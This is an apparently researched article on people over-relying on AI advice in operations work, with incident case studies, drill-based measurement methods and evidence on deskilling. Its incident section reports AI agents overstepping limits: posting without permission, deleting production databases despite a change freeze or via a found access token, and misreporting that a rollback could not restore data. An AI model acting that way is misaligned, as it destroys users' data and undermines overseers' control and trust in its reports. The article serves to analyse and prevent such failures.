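In some recent incidents, a person acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. In one of several incidents that Amazon reviewed in March 2026, an engineer at its retail business followed AI advice based on an outdated wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit the retail website in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the Financial Times found that someone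 had deleted this line before the review meeting.

Amazon disputes much of that reporting. It says the incidents were unrelated, only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. It also calls the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", blaming systems that let an engineer's error spread too far. This does not rule out a role for AI, because the bad advice could have started the incident and the weak safeguards could have made it worse. Amazon's statement does not identify which incident involved AI tools, so there is no good basis for blaming the six-hour outage on AI.

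The engineer accepted the advice, and Amazon's statement does not mention anyone else approving the change. Comparing the wiki with current documentation would probably have caught the mistake. Applying the change to a small part of the system first would have limited the damage.

At Meta, also in March 2026, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee acted on the answer, which exposed large amounts of company and user data for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

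Meta confirmed the incident and rated it at its second-highest severity level, but said that "no user data was mishandled". This could be true even if the wrong engineers had access, since they may not have viewed or misused the data. No one approved the agent's post, and the employee who followed it effectively approved the change. A preview listing who would gain access could have revealed the problem. Comparing access lists right after the change could have shortened the exposure.

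The best-documented case comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes losing the platform's production database in February 2026 while using Claude Code. Grigorev was adding a new website to cloud infrastructure managed with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes resources such as servers and databases. Terraform tracks the resources it manages in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on an old computer.

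Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

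The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. The reason given was that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent go ahead. The command deleted the automated backups along with the database, which held two and a half years of coursework.

A preview of the `destroy` command would have listed the production database for deletion. Testing the backups might have shown that they could be deleted along with it. Amazon's cloud support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with more than 1.9 million rows.

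Grigorev accepts the blame and says he over-relied on the agent. But he had also under-relied on it earlier, when Claude advised keeping the new website's infrastructure separate and he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Following that advice would probably have kept the course platform out of the agent's reach.

Grigorev now reviews every plan, runs Terraform commands by hand and keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated process restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This tests the backup much better than checking that the file exists, although a query that only counts rows would not show whether their data is correct.

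### Incidents in which an agent had too much access

Grigorev had a chance to stop the destructive command. In other incidents, the agent's permissions let it act without approval, before anyone had considered the action, so reading suggestions more carefully would not have helped much.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which provides tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to always show proposed changes before making them.

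Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin's instructions called for a preview, but the system did not enforce one. Giving the agent access only to a test database would have prevented the loss even if the agent ignored every instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute that the agent had deleted the data, and called the incident "unacceptable". He said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to undo changes, and a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes.

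The agent also told Lemkin that the rollback function would not restore the data. Lemkin recovered it anyway, and later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge what the agent said. An engineer dealing with damage from an AI agent should therefore check its account of the damage too. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is also unreliable evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact.

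Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an incident in December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their cloud costs. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual second approval.

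Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An engineer with those permissions could also have deleted the environment manually, but might have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a smaller problem.

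The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. The Financial Times quoted Amazon as saying "in both instances, this was user error" and reported its statement that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be accurate if an AI tool caused a problem inside Amazon without disrupting AWS.

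Checking the engineer's permissions would probably have prevented the December interruption on either account of what happened. A preview might also have prevented it, but only if Kiro had to wait for someone to read the list of planned actions, where "delete" would have stood out.

The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 also depended on excessive permissions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, blames the agent, Railway's software interface and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave it access to the whole Railway account, although narrower tokens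 were available.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab says the interface treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request, but acknowledges that Railway had not made it obvious which token to choose. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to the interface as well. This gives the owner time to notice and reverse a mistaken deletion, though it does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database.

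## Testing whether the checks work and keeping staff skilled

A team can adopt all of these checks and still not know how many wrong suggestions get past them. To find out, it needs a record of its decisions and some suggestions it knows to be wrong. It also needs staff who can find the right answer without AI, and heavy use of AI may make such staff harder to train.

### Logging suggestions, decisions and outcomes

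The log should record each suggestion, what the engineer decided, and whether the suggestion was right. The tool can usually record the first two. In a field study of a university SOC, Banstola and colleagues stored the AI assistant's prompts, outputs, evidence and timestamps, then compared them with the analysts' final reports. They also recorded the version of the assistant's instructions, because analysts could edit them. An operations team should record the model version too, since a rate measured in March may not apply after the vendor changes the tool in June.

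Someone has to establish the outcome later. At Google, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, software drafts a list of the fixes applied once an engineer declares an incident mitigated, and the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects each entry. This takes little effort, but the entries are suggestions too, and a tired engineer who accepts a wrong one adds an error to the data Google uses to judge its AI agents. Google also has experts review a varied sample of incidents by hand.

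After an incident in which an engineer accepted a wrong suggestion, reviewers should find out what the engineer looked at and whether the required check would have exposed the error. The team may need to free up time for the check if nobody did it, and needs a better check if someone did it properly and still missed the error.

Incident reviews find only the errors that caused visible trouble. To estimate the rest, a colleague can re-investigate a random sample of suggestions without knowing what the engineer decided. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which engineers accept 900 and reject 100. The colleague re-investigates all 100 rejected suggestions and a random 100 of the accepted ones, and finds that 24 of the rejected and 4 of the accepted suggestions were wrong. If 4% of all accepted suggestions were wrong, the engineers accepted about 36 wrong suggestions and rejected 24.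 The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, is then 36 out of 60, or 60%.

That estimate is rough because, with 4 errors found in 100, the true share could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 9.8%, and the over-reliance rate from 37% to 79%. At fifteen minutes each, the 200 reviews would take 50 hours.

### Planting errors in an exercise

An exercise takes less work because the team knows in advance which suggestions are wrong. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose deliberately worsening an AI system's advice and recording whether people reject it. The organiser can edit the advice by hand or tell the model to give a convincing false answer. Many companies already do something similar when they send staff fake phishing emails.

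Hunter and colleagues would allow unannounced drills during normal work if the organiser could stop them before they did harm, because people behave more naturally when they don't expect a test. They advise more caution where staff work under time pressure, decisions are irreversible or there are few safeguards. An outage can involve all three, so an operations team should never plant errors in live systems. It can use recordings of past incidents or a separate test system instead. Planted errors could also damage trust. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

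Suppose a team's engineers work through 80 suggestions based on past incidents, including 20 planted errors, and accept 6 of the errors. The estimated over-reliance rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%. The next exercise could easily give 20% or 45% even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The team would need around 80 planted errors to narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way.

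One exercise therefore can't rank individuals. If ten engineers each judged 20 planted errors, and each had a 30% chance of accepting any given error, the best would typically accept about three and the worst about nine. A manager might praise one and retrain the other even though the difference was due to chance.

Some of the six accepted errors may also have little to do with AI. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 17% of analysts working without AI missed the kind of attack that the agent had wrongly cleared for their colleagues. Hunter and colleagues count following advice as over-reliance only when the person would have done better alone. The team can estimate how many errors came from the advice by giving the same cases to similar engineers without the tool. If those engineers made the same mistake in four of the 20 cases, the advice would explain only about two of the six errors, and a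 difference that small could be due to chance.

The exercise should also count the correct suggestions that people reject. Suppose that after some training the engineers accept three of the 20 errors instead of six, but reject 15 of the 60 correct suggestions instead of three. They now make nine more mistakes overall than before the training.

Staff will probably catch a larger share of errors in this exercise than in daily work, because a quarter of the suggestions are wrong and staff know they are being tested. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a realistic set containing 20 errors would need 400 suggestions, which would take more than 13 hours to check at two minutes each. The exercise is more useful for comparing two ways of checking than for predicting how well staff will check suggestions during a night shift.

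Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill, partly so that they don't start rejecting good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. They also suggest watching for anxiety and giving a simple warning before requiring a course. It is still unclear whether any of this reduces over-reliance. They outlined a randomised trial with about 150 medical students, some of whom would get feedback on one or two planted errors, but reported no results.

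### When approval becomes a formality

Between exercises, a team can look at how long people take to approve suggestions and how often they override them. If most changes take at least a minute to read and the median approval takes six seconds, people are probably not reading them. But an engineer who followed the investigation in the incident chat may have read the change before the approval request appeared. Long times can also mislead, because someone may have left the request open during lunch.

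Comparing approval times across changes is more revealing. If a one-line change and a 200-line change both take six seconds, the approver can't be reading both. Setting a minimum time won't fix this, since people can wait and then click. A compulsory comment may not help either. Bainbridge observed that operators required to keep a log to hold their attention can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

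A very low override rate might mean that nobody is checking, or that the tool is nearly always right. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override only 2% of its suggestions.

A healthier-looking override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are using good judgement. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. The first overrides exactly the wrong ones, while the second picks 50 at random and so catches only two or three errors. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the over-reliance rate is zero for the first and about 95% for the second. The team can tell them apart only by finding out which suggestions were wrong, so it is best to treat quick approvals and few overrides as a reason to run an exercise.

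### Reviewing an agent's runbook edits

Approval matters especially for runbook edits, because people and AI tools will follow a bad edit in every later incident. D'Antonio and Xie also looked at this kind of review in their study of on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services.

For the first eight weeks, the AI agent only posted an assessment of each new ticket. For the next nine weeks, it also examined tickets after engineers had resolved them. It compared its first assessment with what the engineers had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and proposed an edit. An engineer could turn the proposal into a change request, which went through the same kind of review as code.

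In one case the agent proposed a step for checking a log file that didn't exist in that system, because it had generalised from another service's runbook. The reviewer discarded the step. D'Antonio and Xie say human review kept all incorrect information out of the documentation, but they don't describe any later audit of the accepted edits.

The agent's proposals did not lead to more runbook updates. The paper's weekly tables list 28 change requests in the first phase and 21 in the second, although its text gives 28 for the whole study. The team handled 77 tickets in the first phase and 155 in the second, so by the tables' counts, updates fell from about 36 per 100 tickets to about 14 after the agent began proposing them. The runbook may have had fewer gaps by the second phase, and one incident can produce several tickets. Workload probably also mattered. In two busy weeks with 48 tickets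 in total, engineers made two updates. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that an agent can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updating runbooks, and warn that people may start ignoring proposals if there are too many.

They also advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because a wrong suggestion can lead it to repeat the mistake. Over the 17 weeks, the documentation grew by a third, to almost 82,000 words. They did not test whether the extra text was useful, and they used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model.

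The agent helped least when a problem was new. In one incident, a rogue internal library caused a problem that no documentation covered, and the agent found a loosely related runbook that was not much help. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook.

### Bainbridge and Google on preserving skills

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice that builds this kind of intuition. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so an operator who has had little practice needs to be more skilled than average.

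An operator who takes over in an emergency also doesn't know the current state of the system well. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and there isn't time for that in an emergency.

Bainbridge argued that early automation could hide the loss of manual skills because former manual operators supervised it, but later generations would not have those skills. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would get the least practice. In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth (2026) applies the argument to SREs and asks where they would develop the intuition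 to solve outages if they handle only those that nobody has seen before.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who lead SRE at Google, call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills cannot keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to set limits for AI agents, choose the data for testing them and govern what they do. Google expects AI to multiply the volume of code changes. They argue that reviewing every line would then lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping, so engineers would review designs and policies instead.

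This argument has some merit, since an engineer who forgets the exact command for moving traffic between data centres loses little if reliable software can do it. But Google's plan still needs people who can diagnose faults. AI Operator, its agent for responding to alerts, passes an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause. Experts also have to verify the reference answers Google uses to grade its agents, which they could hardly do if they couldn't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no data on whether designing limits for agents maintains engineers' ability to diagnose faults.

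### Learning with AI help

The best evidence on keeping staff skilled comes from people learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial run at Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them junior. All had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

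Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, though the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill closest to diagnosing an outage. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which fits Bainbridge's claim that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

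Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven members. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

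The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show what people would remember a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do the work without a carefully written question.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse once they lost it and were more likely to give up. Giving up would be a serious problem in an outage that also took down the AI tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards without it, though those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

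Changing the assistant may limit the loss of skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant led them to hand it less of the work. That may preserve learning, but it has not been shown to leave people better off than working without AI.

### Losing skills people already have

Evidence that experienced staff lose skills is weaker and comes mostly from medicine. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the study was not randomised and covered only three months before and three months after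 the change, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found more while using it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse afterwards than before.

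The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, slightly less than the Polish figure. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

Aviation offers a closer parallel to operations work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of this evidence, cites research on pilots in which automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If that holds for engineers, they may get worse at working out which command is needed while still typing commands fluently. For software engineering, the review found only usage data and people's own reports of lost skills.

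In a survey of 2,500 workers and IT leaders by the IT company GoTo, 39% of workers said reliance on AI had weakened their skills and made them less intelligent, CIO Dive reports. People may misjudge changes in their own abilities, and the question asked about skills and intelligence together.

The evidence therefore supports Bainbridge's warning well for people who are still learning, but is mixed for experienced staff. None of these studies tested on-call engineers. Google could still be right that some manual skills are no longer worth practising, but the evidence gives teams little reason to stop practising diagnosis.

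### Practising without AI

In Catchpoint's survey of reliability engineers, only 6% of respondents had protected learning time, according to APMdigest's *The SRE Report 2026*. Most spent three to four hours a month improving their skills, or about 2% of a full-time job. Only 17% regularly caused failures in production on purpose to see how their systems coped. The survey collected its 418 responses in July and August 2025.

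A team's ordinary records won't show whether its junior staff are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage data show people applying skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones. A new engineer who closes forty tickets a month with AI help could be learning quickly or hardly at all. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, similarly notes that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ in skill. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests without AI favour people who used AI to support their practice over those who used it to avoid practising.

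Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, built two exercises for trainee SOC analysts to practise investigation without the usual tools. One was about a data breach and the other about ransomware. Each trainee began with a short ticket, a network diagram and a list of who had access to what. They had no playbook and had to request each further piece of data. In the first exercise, they also had to explain to a researcher why they wanted it.

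The researchers simplified the logs to no more than five fields so nobody needed to know a particular product. In the data breach, an important clue was that someone had opened shared files their account had no permission to use. A trainee could find this by comparing the logs with the access list. Each trainee then wrote a report on what had happened and how to fix it, and the session ended with a group discussion.

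Twenty-five students took part over five sessions. They enjoyed the format and felt it would help their careers. The study was observational, so it can't show whether they became better investigators than people trained another way.

An operations team could adapt the format with little effort by saving the logs from an old outage and asking an engineer who wasn't there to find the cause without AI. When the engineer requests a log, a colleague would ask what they expect to see in it, then hand it over. At ninety minutes a month, this would take up to half of the learning time that most of Catchpoint's respondents have. The team could also adapt Bainbridge's hands-on period by having engineers investigate minor incidents themselves before opening the AI's diagnosis.

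Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies rather than set responses, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge also wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A drill in which the engineer looks up the right runbook would have the same weakness.

We don't know whether regular drills keep engineers good at diagnosis. A large organisation could find out by starting drills in a randomly chosen half of its teams and, six months later, giving every team the same unfamiliar incidents to diagnose without AI. The test should also include some incidents with a wrong AI diagnosis attached, because engineers who can find a cause without AI may still accept a wrong one from the tool.
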